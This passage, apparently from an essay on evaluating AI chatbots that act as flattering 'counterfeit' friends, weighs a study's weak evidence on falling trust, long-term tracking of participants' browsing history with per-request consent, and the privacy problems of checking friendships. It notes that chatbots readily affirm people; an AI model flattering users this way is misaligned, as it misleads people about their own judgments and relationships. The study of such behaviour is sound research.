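The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. Of the five measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If the measures were independent and nothing had changed, at least one would show a change this significant about 20 per cent of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say they can't tell better judgment from hindsight bias. An email on the same topic doesn't show that anyone had acted on the advice. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily chatbots affirm people,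 so the study may have changed the opinions it was recording.

A later reflection is still a judgment, but a better-informed one. A year after the introduction, the newcomer knows whether the acquaintance kept writing, and she also knows what she wanted from the friendship, which a record of their messages wouldn't show. She will probably change her mind about him if he dropped her, but if he is still flattering her, she may be as wrong as she was at the start. Her reflection therefore helps most with counterfeits that have already failed. A judge who isn't under the flatterer's influence might help with the others.

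### Following people for months

All three methods require developers to keep track of people after a conversation ends. BITE stored participants' browsing history on their own computers. At each follow-up, it asked them to share the relevant sites, visit times and page titles from the period between the conversation and the email. They could refuse each time. The design is based on Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information is used in a way that fits the context in which people shared it. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as choosing which pages to share.

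This would be fairly easy to extend to a pupil's learning. She already expects tests, and a developer needs little more than her score and which tutor she had. Her parents would have to agree if she is a child, and the developer shouldn't pass a poor result on to her school without permission.

Friendship is harder because the record also belongs to the other person. If the newcomer shares her messages, she shares what the acquaintance told her about his divorce, even though he never agreed to take part. Asking for his consent would be fairer, but it would shrink the sample. If 60 per cent of people agree, and each decides independently, both people will agree in only 36 per cent of pairs. Asking him would also reveal that someone is checking whether he is a real friend, which gives a flatterer a reason to behave well during the study and might offend a real friend.

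Asking permission each time has a drawback for the developers too. People may be least willing to share the weeks when a friendship went wrong, and those weeks would be the most useful for telling a friend from a counterfeit.
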